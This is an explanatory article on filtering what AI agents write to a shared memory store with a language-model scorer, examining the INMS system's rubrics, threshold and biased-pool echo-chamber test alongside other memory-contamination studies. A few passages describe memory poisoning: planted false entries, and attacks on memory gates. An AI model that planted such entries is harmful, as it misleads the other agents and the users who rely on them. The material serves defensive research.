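# Filtering what AI agents write to a shared store with a language-model scorer

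## What it means to filter entries before they reach a shared store

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to work through a task in steps. The model picks an action, such as running code or searching a folder, reads the result, and picks the next action. The model does not change between tasks, so the agent loses what it found out in one task unless the program saves it. Developers therefore give agents a memory, often a database of short texts. A database that several agents write to and read from is called a shared store, or pool.

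Filtering a shared store means checking each proposed entry before other agents can read it. One way is to have a language model score each entry and reject any that scores below a threshold. How well this works depends on how often the model scores entries wrongly and on what effect the wrongly accepted entries have.

### The agent memory loop

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, describes an agent's memory with two functions. The first produces the agent's next action from the current input, the entries retrieved from memory, and the agent's goals. The second produces the next state of the memory from the old memory, the input, the action, and any feedback the action brought. The entries an agent reads therefore affect its actions, which in turn affect what it writes for the next reader.

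GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs a shared store of this kind for its Copilot assistants. One agent writes code, another reviews proposed changes, and a third works in the developer's terminal. GitHub (2026) describes a review agent that notices the same version number in three files. The agent uses a storage tool to write an entry recording that the version must match across the client software, the server and the documentation. It adds the three file locations as citations and a reason for remembering the fact. When the coding agent later changes the number in one file, it finds the entry in its prompt and changes the other two.

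In GitHub's trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it did not. The store has been on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

Du imagines an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain service always fails when called with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. If the belief is in a shared store, every other agent avoids the call too.

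Agents also tend to take stored claims at face value. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents write to a common store over six rounds, then questioned a separate model that could see only the store. When the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, that model repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of cases, across all four model families they tested. This is a harsh test because the answering model had nowhere else to look. An agent that can also read the source code stands a better chance of catching the error, but many agents consult a memory to avoid looking things up again.

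An agent that retrieves a flawed solution may copy the flaw into its own work, and the program may then store that work too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this error propagation. One bad entry can become several that appear to confirm one another.

### One candidate, from proposal to reuse

GitHub's account doesn't describe a scoring step when an agent writes an entry. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a hypothetical one might handle the version-number entry.

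The review agent submits its text as a candidate, which no other agent can see yet. The gate (the whole admission step) may first use fixed rules to check whether the cited files exist and whether the store already holds the same fact. A language model, the scorer, then grades the candidate against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Suppose the rubric allows 50 points for support from the cited lines, 30 for likely use in later tasks and 20 for clarity. The scorer awards 45, 25 and 15, for a total of 85. The threshold is 75, so the gate admits the entry. A vaguer candidate, such as "remember to check the version number", might score 45 and be rejected.

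Some designs can do more than accept or reject an entry. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MAC, a system that can also merge a candidate with an older entry it contradicts if the candidate scores higher. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a gate can request more evidence, leave the claim in the private memory of the agent that wrote it, or abstain.

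Agents see an admitted entry only when the program retrieves it. When another agent starts a task, perhaps days later, the program searches the store for entries that resemble the task and puts the best matches in that agent's prompt. Unless the designers include each entry's score, the agent can't see whether an entry barely passed with a 75 or scored 98.

The scorer can check the claim only if it can open the three files. If it has only the candidate's text, it can judge only whether the claim sounds right, so a confident, tidy, false sentence will score well on clarity and quite possibly on support.

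### Two later chances to catch an error

Filtering entries before they reach the shared store is the earliest of three ways to stop a bad entry. A system can also screen entries when an agent retrieves them, or delete them from the store later.

GitHub chose to screen entries at retrieval. Its engineers considered a separate service to tidy the store in the background, but decided that it would cost too much at their scale and that they would still need checks at reading time. Instead, an agent must open the cited lines in the current version of the code before relying on a stored fact. If the code contradicts the fact, GitHub encourages the agent in its prompt to store a corrected version. GitHub tested this by planting false entries whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent places, and reports that the agents consistently caught and corrected them. A hasty generalisation that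 cites real lines of code would be harder to catch.

A gate checks each candidate entry once, before it is stored, while a retrieval screen has to run on every read. However, the screen can take account of changes made after an entry was written, such as a developer reorganising the files. There is also a security argument for screening at retrieval. AAIF's developer guide *Agent memory* cites a benchmark of attacks on agent memory in which defences that act only at write time were weak, particularly against harmless-looking entries that did damage in combination.

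Deletion is the last safeguard and repairs the least damage. According to GitHub's documentation, its store drops any entry that goes unused for 28 days, and repository owners can remove entries by hand. A popular false entry could stay, since successful use may reset the 28-day limit, so the citation check has to catch it. Xiong and colleagues tested a more targeted rule, which removes a record once agents have retrieved it more than a set number of times and its average usefulness is at or below a cutoff. Such a record has already served as an example several times before it is removed. AAIF also warns that deleting an original can leave the same information in a summary, a user profile or a cache.

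*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research has focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from mistakes or giving information up.

### From private ratings to a guarded pool

The components of the gate appeared separately in 2023. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) simulated a small town whose inhabitants were language-model agents. Each time an agent formed a memory, the model rated its poignancy from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. The system had no gate, so every observation went into the agent's record whatever its rating. The rating only helped determine which memories the agent retrieved later, along with how recent and relevant they were.

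*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and uses a pass-or-fail check instead of a points scale. The agent writes small programs, such as one for crafting a stone shovel, and keeps the working ones in a library of skills. A second instance of the same model, GPT-4, judges from the state of the game whether a program has done its job. Only programs that pass enter the library, and after four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task. The judge has concrete evidence to use, such as whether the shovel is in the inventory. The library belongs to one agent, so a mistaken pass could harm only that agent.

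*INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) combined the two ideas by using an LLM scorer with a rubric and a threshold to filter entries before they reached a pool shared by several agents.

### Four measures and one formula

Evaluating a gate requires a set of candidates whose quality is already known. Four numbers then describe the gate's performance. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) defines three of them, and the fourth is the false-admission rate.

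- Admission precision is the share of admitted entries that are good.
- Admission recall is the share of good candidates that the gate admits.
- The false-admission rate is the share of bad candidates that the gate admits.
- The contamination rate is the share of entries in the store that are wrong. If every entry came through the gate, it equals one minus the admission precision.

Recall and the false-admission rate describe how the gate treats each kind of candidate. Contamination is what the reading agents live with, and it depends on the supply of candidates as well. To see how, let *e* be the share of candidates that are bad, *f* the false-admission rate and *r* the recall. Out of *N* candidates, *eN* are bad, and the gate admits *efN* of those. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are good, and the gate admits (1 − *e*)*rN*. Divide the bad admissions by all admissions, and *N* cancels:

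*c* = *ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

If a fifth of 1,000 candidates are bad (*e* = 0.2), a gate with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 admits 720 of the 800 good candidates and 60 of the 200 bad ones. The store then holds 780 entries, of which 7.7% are bad, compared with 20% if every candidate were admitted. The gate also rejects 80 good candidates.

A gate that lets through nearly a third of the bad candidates can therefore still leave a fairly clean store, provided that most of what agents write is sound. If half the candidates are bad, the same gate leaves a store in which 25% of the entries are wrong, so contamination rates are not comparable between experiments with different mixes of candidates. Zhang and Li used an even mix of good and bad candidates in all three of their contaminated test sets.

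Rearranging the formula shows what the gate contributes:

*c* / (1 − *c*) = [*e* / (1 − *e*)] × (*f* / *r*)

The left side is the ratio of bad to good entries in the store, and the gate multiplies the incoming ratio by *f*/*r*. A stricter gate does not necessarily lower this ratio. For example, a gate that rejects two thirds of the bad candidates and two thirds of the good ones leaves it unchanged.

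This is close to what Li and colleagues observed when they used the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. It admitted 32.5% of false candidates and 32.3% of true ones. The much stronger Claude Opus 5 admitted 47.3% and 43.5%, which is slightly worse than no selection. Both judges roughly halved the number of reads made while a false belief was in the store, as expected from gates that admit less of everything. A gate can therefore reduce exposure to errors without making the average entry more likely to be true.

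The formula treats *e* as fixed, a limitation that matters particularly for shared stores, where agents may copy stored errors into new work and so raise the share of bad candidates. If that share rose from 0.2 to 0.4, 18% of the entries passed by the gate in the example would be wrong, even with the same scorer. The share could also fall, since a cleaner store should lead to cleaner candidates. Detecting which way a system is drifting takes more than one round of measurement.

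### What counts as a good entry

All four measures depend on how "good" is defined, and the definition differs across the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues, the A-MAC team, consider a candidate good if it is worth keeping for later tasks. Zhang and Li count a fact as good if its source conversation or document supports it. Xiong and colleagues compare a stored solution with the known correct answer. Gao and Zhang use quality under the rubric, which for a limerick includes wit and rhyme. In that last case, the scorer's judgment is itself the standard, so calculating a false-admission rate requires a second, independent judgment.

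An entry can easily be bad in one of these senses but not in another. Zhang and Li give the example of a memory that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source has 2012. The false sentence is as relevant, new and recent as the true one, so a gate that scores only those qualities can't distinguish them. If a fifth of the entries in a store are "bad", they may be false in one experiment and only clutter in another, which is a much less serious problem.

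## A scorer with a rubric for each domain: the INMS memory pool

INMS, short for Interactive Memory Sharing, fills its shared pool with agents' past questions and answers, which serve as examples in later work. Gao and Zhang posted the paper in April 2024 and later revised it. In the current version, the scorer is OpenAI's gpt-4o, which they call a dialogue moderator. They built the system for open-ended tasks such as writing poems and planning trips. Answers to these tasks are hard to filter because there is no answer key for a program to check them against.

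### Nine agents and their pools

The nine agents work in three domains. In literary creation, one agent writes limericks, one writes sonnets and one writes wuyanlüshi, a classical Chinese form with five syllables per line. The logic domain has agents for puzzles, riddles and puns, and the planning domain has agents for fitness, study and travel plans. In the basic arrangement, each domain has its own pool, which its three agents share.

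Each entry pairs a prompt with an agent's answer. When a question arrives, a retriever supplies up to three similar entries as examples. The resulting prompt and the agent's answer become a new candidate entry. The program also trains the retriever on every candidate that the scorer passes.

In the first version of the paper, this training starts by using BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, to find the existing entries closest to the new one. For each of these, a language model estimates how likely an agent that has seen it would be to contradict the new answer. The program labels the entries with the lowest estimates as useful examples and those with the highest as poor ones, and adjusts the retriever to tell them apart. Agents may copy a wrongly admitted answer, and INMS also uses that answer to judge which other entries are useful.

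Gao and Zhang collected about 1,000 question-answer pairs. Before the experiment began, they placed 20% of each agent's pairs in the pool by hand, without running them through the scorer. They gave the agents only the questions from another 40%, so that the agents would produce new candidates, and kept the last 40% for testing. Each agent had about 44 test questions on average, so small differences between scores mean little.

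### How the rubrics came about

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The INMS rubrics are analytic, and each domain has its own.

A language model wrote the rubrics, because Gao and Zhang assumed that a model would better understand criteria it had devised itself. They had it produce several drafts, combined these into one rubric per domain, and reviewed the result by hand. The reviewers considered whether the criteria suited the agent's own task and whether they would favour entries that other agents in the domain could use, which Gao and Zhang thought a model might overlook. They fixed the rubrics before the system ran so that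 every candidate in a domain would be scored against the same criteria.

Later work gives some reason to distrust the drafting step. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by experts with rubrics written by models on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. Even the strongest models judged considerably worse with their own rubrics than with the human ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that health rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a small open model, captured some of the general intent of human rubrics but missed their detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer to the human ones.

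Neither result refutes the assumption behind INMS. A model might apply its own criteria consistently and still have chosen the wrong ones. Most of the criteria in the INMS rubrics are sensible, and the problem is how many points each one is worth.

### From score ranges to a total

Awarding a poem exactly 7 out of 10 for wit implies more precision than most readers could defend. INMS therefore works with a range of points for each criterion. If the range for criterion *i* runs from *a*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ, the total is the sum of the midpoints:

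*S* = Σ (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) / 2

One of the published rubrics, written for a pool that all nine agents share, includes point ranges. It allows up to 25 points for accuracy, 20 each for relevance, completeness and clarity, and 15 for creativity. Suppose an answer is mostly accurate with minor errors (15 to 24 points), is fully relevant (20), leaves out a minor detail (10 to 19), is perfectly clear (20) and shows some creativity (8 to 14). The midpoints of 19.5, 20, 14.5, 20 and 11 add up to 85. If the answer instead strayed slightly off topic, its relevance score would drop to the range of 10 to 19 and the midpoint total to 79.5.

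The midpoint discards the width of the range. Ranges of 4 to 6 and 0 to 10 both count as 5, although the first is a firm judgment and the second conveys almost no information. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) identifies a related problem with rubric scoring in general. Models judge tone or helpfulness less reliably than format or length, yet the usual sum treats every criterion as equally reliable. A gate that kept the ranges could at least hold back candidates with highly uncertain scores.

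It is also unclear how faithfully the scorer follows the formula. The published scoring prompt contains the rubric, the question, the answer, a note that the pair may later serve as an example, and an instruction to return a number between 0 and 100. The scorer has to compute the total itself, and it could instead return a number based on an overall impression. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test of models on accounting tasks, avoids this problem. Its judge returns only a pass or a fail on each of six criteria, and ordinary code then computes the total using fixed weights.

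In the first version of INMS, the language model also chose the threshold. Gao and Zhang later fixed it at 81, based on averages of the scorer's output. They did not set it using entries already known to be good or bad, so the number alone doesn't show how many of either kind would pass.

### What a threshold of 81 lets through

A rubric score is usually a weighted sum. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the standard form, *s* = Σ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₖ is that criterion's share of the total. In such a sum, points on one criterion can make up for failure on another.

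At a threshold of 81, a candidate can lose 19 points and still get in. A single criterion can therefore keep an entry out only if it is worth at least 20 points and the scorer awards almost none of them. The cases in the table come from arithmetic on the published rubrics, and Gao and Zhang did not run them as experiments.

| Rubric | Hypothetical entry | Points lost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
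| Logic | Wrong answer, excellent in every other way | 10 | 90 | Admitted |
| Logic | Correct answer to a very well-known question | 30 | 70 | Rejected |
| Plans | Plan that nobody could carry out, otherwise excellent | 20 | 80 | Rejected |
| Literary | Flawless sonnet | 30 | 70 | Rejected |
| Pool for all nine agents | Several misleading errors, otherwise excellent | 15.5 | 84.5 | Admitted |

The logic rubric gives 10 points for a correct answer, 15 for a creative question, and 10 for logical consistency, which means that the answer follows correctly from the question. If a scorer treats a wrong answer as inconsistent too, it takes off 20 points, and an otherwise perfect entry fails with 80. But a wrong answer to a riddle can still follow from the question, and if the scorer judges it consistent, the entry loses only 10 points and passes with 90.

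Another 35 points in this rubric depend only on the question: 10 for its clarity, 15 for its creativity and 10 for its difficulty. The agent didn't write the question, so these points don't measure the quality of its answer.

The same rubric that could admit a clever falsehood with a score of 90 can also reject good material. One question in the data is why round manhole covers are better than square ones, and the reference answer is that a square cover can fall through the hole along its diagonal. This answer is correct but well known. The rubric deducts up to 15 points for a common question and up to 15 more for a commonly known answer, so a strict scorer would give the pair 70 and reject it.

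The plan rubric does better, because feasibility alone is worth 20 points. A travel plan that requires someone to be in two cities on the same morning loses all 20 and fails by one point. But if the scorer rates feasibility at 0 to 4 instead of 0, the midpoint is 2, and the plan gets in with 82.

The literary rubric has a different fault. It combines the criteria for three verse forms in one list whose points add up to 100. Read literally, the rubric limits a sonnet to 70, because a sonnet gets no points for five-syllable lines, humour or a limerick's AABBA rhyme scheme. A wuyanlüshi can score at most 60, because it loses the points for humour and limerick rhyme and another 20 for a sonnet's structure and turn of thought. A limerick can score at most 80, because it loses 20 points for five-syllable lines and sonnet structure.

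On that reading, no poem could enter the pool. Agents' answers did enter it, so the scorer can't have applied the rubric as written. It may have skipped the criteria for other verse forms and rescaled the rest, or just given an overall mark. Either way, a score of 81 in this domain doesn't correspond to 81 of the published points.

A separate rubric for each verse form would fix the literary problem. The logic rubric needs a way to stop points for creativity from making up for a wrong answer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that grades AI coding agents on weighted criteria, has one. The engineers who write the tasks can mark some criteria as "blockers". If a blocker fails, the total is capped, for example at 60% of full marks. Some tasks also have preconditions that carry no weight, such as leaving a project's existing tests untouched, and a run that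 violates one scores zero.

If correctness were a blocker in the INMS logic rubric, with a cap of 60, the wrong but entertaining answer's score would drop from 90 to 60 and the gate would reject it.

However, a blocker makes a mistake in judging that one criterion more serious. Vrdoljak and colleagues check most of their criteria by running code, and criteria judged by a language model carry only 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. In INMS, a language model judges every criterion. If it marked a correct answer to a riddle as wrong, the blocker would exclude a good entry that the present rubric would let in.

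### A prose answer in the poetry pool

Gao and Zhang print one entry from the literary pool in full. It begins with an older question-answer pair that the retriever had supplied as an example, a question about a mirror that reflects the soul followed by a five-line verse. The entry then gives the question the agent had to answer, a request for the legend of a clock that can pause time. The agent answers with a paragraph of prose that repeats the question, explains that the answer "would be the tale of a mystical clock", and compares the clock with the mirror.

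Only the seeds skipped the scorer, so an agent's answer should have passed it. The literary rubric gives prose no points for five-syllable lines, rhyme or sonnet structure, which limits the entry to 70 before any deduction for ignoring the conventions of the form. The scorer may have scored the entry too high. It may also have given credit for the verse in the older pair, since a candidate includes the whole prompt and a good example there could raise the score of a poor new answer.

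The sonnet agent later retrieved this entry when it had to write about beauty that conceals a loved one's faults. Its prompt then contained the mirror, the clock and the new request. The agent still produced fourteen lines of verse in rhyming couplets. The prose example did no visible harm here, though it is hard to see how it helped.

The nesting could become a problem. The first version of the paper states that an entry keeps the enlarged prompt, with its examples, rather than the original question alone. If an agent retrieves three seeds, its new entry holds four question-answer pairs. An entry built from three of those holds 13, and one built from three of the next generation holds 40. These are upper limits, because the retriever will often choose shorter entries. But a single score for 40 pairs is not a useful grade of the newest answer. Deletion also gets harder, because removing the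 clock entry would leave its text inside every later entry that had used it as an example.

### Gains that copying could explain

Gao and Zhang measure success mainly with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of an answer, in context, with those of a reference answer. A score near 1 means the two are very similar. Similarity is an awkward standard for creative work. The reference sonnets are Shakespeare's, so an excellent sonnet unlike his gets a low score.

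The largest gain is in limericks. With gpt-4o as the agent's model, the average BERTScore rose from 0.52 without memories to 0.93 with them. But the limericks printed in the paper follow a template. One about a star that twinkles with a secret and another about a mirror both open with "There once was a", and their second, fourth and fifth lines are identical. The remaining words come almost entirely from the question, so an agent that has seen one example can fill in the blanks for the next.

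Results in the first version of the paper, which used GPT-3.5-Turbo, fit this explanation. That version also reports ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences an answer shares with the reference. For limericks, ROUGE-2 rose from 0.06 without memories to 0.75 with three. Two poets writing independently on the same subject would not share nearly that many word pairs. For sonnets, which have no such template, ROUGE-2 rose only from 0.02 to 0.10 and BERTScore from 0.48 to 0.53.

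The agents could have learned the template from the seeds alone, which were reference answers already in the pool before the scorer had rated anything. The template isn't a true limerick, because its lines end in "soul", "new", "whole", "through" and "grew", which don't rhyme AABBA. A scorer that followed the literary rubric would have taken points off the answers that the test rewards agents for imitating.

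The planning tasks have a similar mismatch. The rubric gives points for detail, for fitting the plan to the user and for explaining the reasons behind it. The sample reference plan, for someone who wants to learn Python for data analysis, has little of any of these. It is one short sentence about starting with the basics, moving on to data libraries and practising on projects. In an intermediate version of the paper, three memories raised the BERTScore of agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo from 0.45 to 0.71 for travel plans and from 0.46 to 0.65 for fitness plans. The memories may have helped mainly by showing agents how brief the reference answers were.

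Riddle scores, by contrast, fell on some measures. In the first version, ROUGE-2 for riddles fell from 0.71 without memories to 0.32 with one, and recovered only to 0.62 with three. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, fell from 0.80 to 0.48 and ended at 0.75. BERTScore fell from 0.86 to 0.64, then rose to 0.88. The agent may have given more wrong answers after seeing an example. It may also have added extra words to correct answers, as in the clock entry, which would lower ROUGE without making the answers wrong. Riddles usually have a definite solution, so a count of correct answers would have been more informative than any of these scores.

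### Separate pools and one integrated pool

Gao and Zhang also tried putting all nine agents' entries in one integrated pool. On the whole this didn't help, though they had expected more variety and thought that an entry from an unrelated domain might help an agent approach a question differently. In the intermediate version, the limerick score for agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 0.87 with a pool for the literary domain to 0.60 with the integrated pool, and the travel score fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The scores for puns and study plans did not change. In the current version, agents running on gpt-4o did worse on four of the nine tasks with the integrated pool than with no memories at all.

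The experiment changed both the mix of entries and the standard for admitting them, so it can't show which of the two lowered the scores. The retriever may have found less suitable examples in the mixed pool. The limerick agent, for instance, would lose its advantage whenever it failed to retrieve the template. The integrated pool also had its own rubric, which gave points for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and creativity. That rubric doesn't mention rhyme or metre, and a logic answer with several misleading errors could pass it with 84.5.

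### No run without the scorer

Gao and Zhang also tested the agents after adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the new memories to the pool. Most agents improved as the pool grew, and several levelled off towards the end. Because the seeds were in the pool throughout, this is the paper's best evidence that the agents' own entries were useful. It does not show that the scorer chose them well, since an unfiltered pool might have produced the same improvement.

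Only one experiment in the paper, a separate test with a deliberately biased pool, bears directly on the gate. Gao and Zhang report no run of the main experiment without the scorer or at any threshold other than 81. Their comparison of retrievers tests another part of the system. The gains therefore reflect the combination of seeds, retrieval and new entries, and the results don't show whether the gate contributed or how much.

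Comparing versions of the paper doesn't isolate the scorer's effect. In the intermediate version, which used gpt-3.5-turbo as the scorer, the limerick score for agents running on gpt-4o rose only from 0.50 to 0.59. With gpt-4o as the scorer, the final score was 0.93. The better scorer could have caused some of that difference, but so could any other change between the versions. In the intermediate version, a much smaller model, open-mistral-7b, also reached 0.93 on limericks with the weaker scorer.

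A proper test would need at least three pools: one with only the seeds, one with the seeds and every candidate, and one with the seeds and the candidates that passed. A fourth pool, with the seeds and the same number of candidates as passed but chosen at random, would be worth adding because a smaller pool may be easier to search whatever it contains.

All the models in these experiments are now old. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran their coding benchmark on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are several generations newer than gpt-4o. A current model would probably recognise more wrong answers to riddles. But if it applied the logic rubric as written, it would deduct only 10 points for the error and admit the answer with a score of 90. It might also follow the literary rubric more closely than gpt-4o did and so reject every sonnet.

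## A pool seeded with bad entries: the INMS echo chamber test

Gao and Zhang ran one experiment that bears more directly on the gate. It tested whether a shared pool could recover from a bad start that leads to what they call an echo chamber, in which agents read poor examples, imitate them and store more of the same.

For each of the three domains, Gao and Zhang built a starting pool in which 75% of the question-answer pairs were significantly biased. The scorer rated half of these biased pairs near 0 and the other half near 50. The agents then answered new questions, and the gate filtered their answers as usual. They measured performance with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the new entries added.

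At first the agents did badly because they kept retrieving flawed examples and copying them. Their performance recovered as new entries came in, and ended close to the best scores of agents that started with an ordinary pool. Gao and Zhang conclude that the scorer and the updated retriever can break the cycle of retrieving and copying flawed examples, but the experiment can't show how much of the recovery the scorer caused.

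### Dilution without removal

The gate judges only candidates. Gao and Zhang put the biased pairs in the pool themselves, and INMS has no step that rescores or deletes an old entry, so every biased pair was still there at the end. Their share fell because the pool grew around them. If a pool starts with *S* entries, *B* of them bad, and the gate then admits *A* good ones, the bad share is

*c* = *B* / (*S* + *A*)

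Gao and Zhang don't report this share, but the data split in their main experiment, about 200 seeds and 400 new candidates across all domains, can illustrate it. If 150 of the seeds are biased and every new entry is clean, the biased share falls as follows.

| New questions answered | Biased share if the gate admits every answer | Biased share if it admits half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
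| 25% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 42.9% |
| 100% | 25% | 37.5% |

The right-hand column may be more accurate. Gao and Zhang set the threshold at the average score of all the pairs in their datasets, so an agent whose answers scored about as well as the reference answers would pass roughly half the time.

Even the lower figure of 25% leaves many biased entries in the pool. An agent reads up to three entries. If the retriever picked three at random, the share of prompts containing only biased examples would fall from 42% at the start to under 2% at the end, but 58% of prompts at the end would still contain at least one. Agents could then get close to their usual scores only if they ignored bad examples that appear alongside good ones, or if the retriever stopped supplying the bad ones.

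The retriever could well have kept biased pairs out of some prompts. INMS trains it on each admitted answer, so a good new answer should push similar but biased pairs down the ranking, even though they stay in the pool. This effect is separate from dilution and could produce a recovery even if the biased share of the pool hardly changed.

### What removal would change

A pool that overwrites old entries can get much cleaner than one that only grows. In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 10% of the entries from an agent's first round of tasks and blanked the field with the action or lesson, keeping the titles so that the retriever would still find them. After ten rounds, bad entries made up 1.02% of a pool that only grew, compared with the 1% that dilution alone would give if every round added the same number of entries. The small excess fits a case Yang and colleagues observed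 in that pool, where showing an agent a blank entry led to one more entry with the same blank action.

The paper's own system keeps at most four entries per task and replaces them as new experience arrives. It overwrote most of the blank entries within three rounds, and by the end only 0.15% of its entries were blank. Agents using it solved 82.0% of tasks in the last round, compared with 79.2% for agents using the growing pool, though the two systems differ in more than replacement.

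The biased pairs would have been easy to remove. The scorer had already rated them near 0 and near 50, so applying the threshold of 81 to the existing pool would have deleted them all on the first day. INMS is not unusual in lacking such a rule. Li and colleagues let agents contest, demote or replace stored beliefs in every round of their benchmark, but none of the policies they compared ever retracted a belief, so all 1,695 false beliefs that got in went uncorrected.

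Deletion alone might not have restored performance, however. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents that have a correct record, a corrupted one or none at all. Removing the corrupted record cut the rate of unsafe actions to 9.3% but did little to improve task completion, because the agent lacked information it needed. Deleting 150 biased pairs from the illustrative INMS pool would leave 50 seeds for nine agents, or five or six each. The new entries therefore aided the recovery both by outnumbering the bad examples and by giving the agents good ones to copy.

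A removal step can also delete the wrong things. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tests a gate that can invalidate stored claims as well as reject new ones. Over 122 items under attack, the gate rejected 3 candidates and invalidated stored claims 123 times, and some of those claims were true. Compared with a run without the gate, answer accuracy (F1) was 0.075 lower and successful attacks rose from 7 to 9. Detecting this harm required the run without the gate.

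### When new entries are no cleaner than the pool

Dilution lowers the bad share only while the admitted entries are cleaner than the pool they join, which is easy when the pool starts 75% bad. If half of the 400 new entries in the illustration were bad and the gate admitted all of them, the bad share would still fall from 75% to 58%. A pool that starts this way could therefore recover even with a poor gate or no gate.

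Suppose the agents would give bad answers to 30% of the new questions. The pool would end up 45% bad with no gate and 31% bad with a perfect one. Both pools would be much cleaner than at the start, so performance would probably rise in both cases. The scorer's contribution is the difference between the two, which a single run with the scorer on can't measure.

But ungated pools do not always recover. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a store that an agent only adds to. It began with ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the program drew eight records at random, the model answered a question from them, and the program stored the answer. Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 ended with a mostly clean one, and the other eight finished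 in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from 2025, ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

The invented company is a hard case because the model has no prior knowledge to compare with the records. Chen and colleagues also tested real capital cities. When every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals least familiar to them and 41% for the most familiar. An INMS agent can write a passable limerick or trip plan without any examples, so its pool is probably more likely to recover without a gate. This is a guess that the missing run would have settled.

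A gate can also make a store less accurate. When Chen and colleagues admitted only answers that agreed with the majority of the store, the gate rejected corrections, and stores that began mostly false ended up 99.3% false, whichever model was answering. The INMS scorer compares each candidate with a rubric and doesn't consult the pool, so it won't reject a good answer for disagreeing with a biased majority. This is an advantage when the pool starts out 75% bad.

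Good entries also help more when they arrive early. Chen and colleagues added 15 records known to be true over the 150 steps. The store ended mostly false in 20% of runs when the true records came first, 33% when they were spread out and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% when there were none. In the INMS illustration, the first 100 clean entries lower the biased share by 25 percentage points and the last 100 by only 5. A gate that rejects good answers early on, while the pool is at its worst, keeps out the entries that would have helped most.

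### Bad entries that the scorer had already failed

All the biased pairs in the test scored far below the threshold. If an agent copied one faithfully, the copy would presumably score about as badly, and the gate would reject it. The test therefore used errors that the scorer could already recognise.

Gao and Zhang don't define bias or describe a biased pair in their account of the test, but the rubrics give some idea of what the scores imply. A pair scores near 0 on the logic rubric only if it fails on nearly everything, including clarity and relevance. Well-written wrong answers can pass on that rubric, so a pool seeded with them would be a much harder test. The gate could admit their copies along with the sound answers, and the bad share might not fall at all. The same goes for any slant that the scorer rates highly, such as a preference for familiar phrasing.

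Plausible errors also seem to do more damage than random text once they are in a memory. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its text memory every night. In some runs, the experimenters corrupted 40% of the material for the rewrite, either by changing details or by substituting random text. The nightly rewrite lowered the agent's accuracy by 8 points with clean material, 14 with random text and 21 with wrong details.

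For some questions, the answer appeared in several places, at least one of them intact. The agent got 79% of these questions right when the damaged copies were random text, but only 40% when they contained wrong details. It seems to have noticed the random text, since it wrote 112 notes marking content as corrupted in one run with random text and only one in the corresponding run with wrong details.

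Dilution relies on agents favoring good copies over bad ones when they see both. These results suggest that agents often do this when the bad copy is obviously bad, but often don't when it is believable. If the INMS pairs that scored near 0 were as poor as their scores suggest, the agents may have recovered quickly because those pairs were easy to disregard. The pairs that scored near 50 are harder to judge, so separate results for the two halves would have helped.

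### What a decisive version would need

The smallest adequate design has four arms, one for each combination of scorer on or off and retriever learning or fixed. All four use the same biased seeds and the same new questions. If performance recovers just as fast with the scorer off, the scorer did not contribute to the recovery. If performance recovers only where the retriever keeps learning, dilution alone was not enough.

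The retriever probably matters. In Gao and Zhang's comparison on ordinary pools, a language-model judge gave limericks 0.15 when the examples were picked at random, 0.90 when the keyword method BM25 picked them, and 0.97 when the trained INMS retriever did. BM25 would be a convenient fixed retriever for the biased pool.

A fixed retriever can stop new entries from diluting bad ones. Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity to a question that never changed. In a trial run, this returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, so the model never read the new entries added to the store. Every run that started 90% false under this ranking ended mostly false. INMS agents face varied questions, so their retriever would not repeat the same results so consistently, but it could still keep returning a biased pair that closely matches a common question, however large the pool grew.

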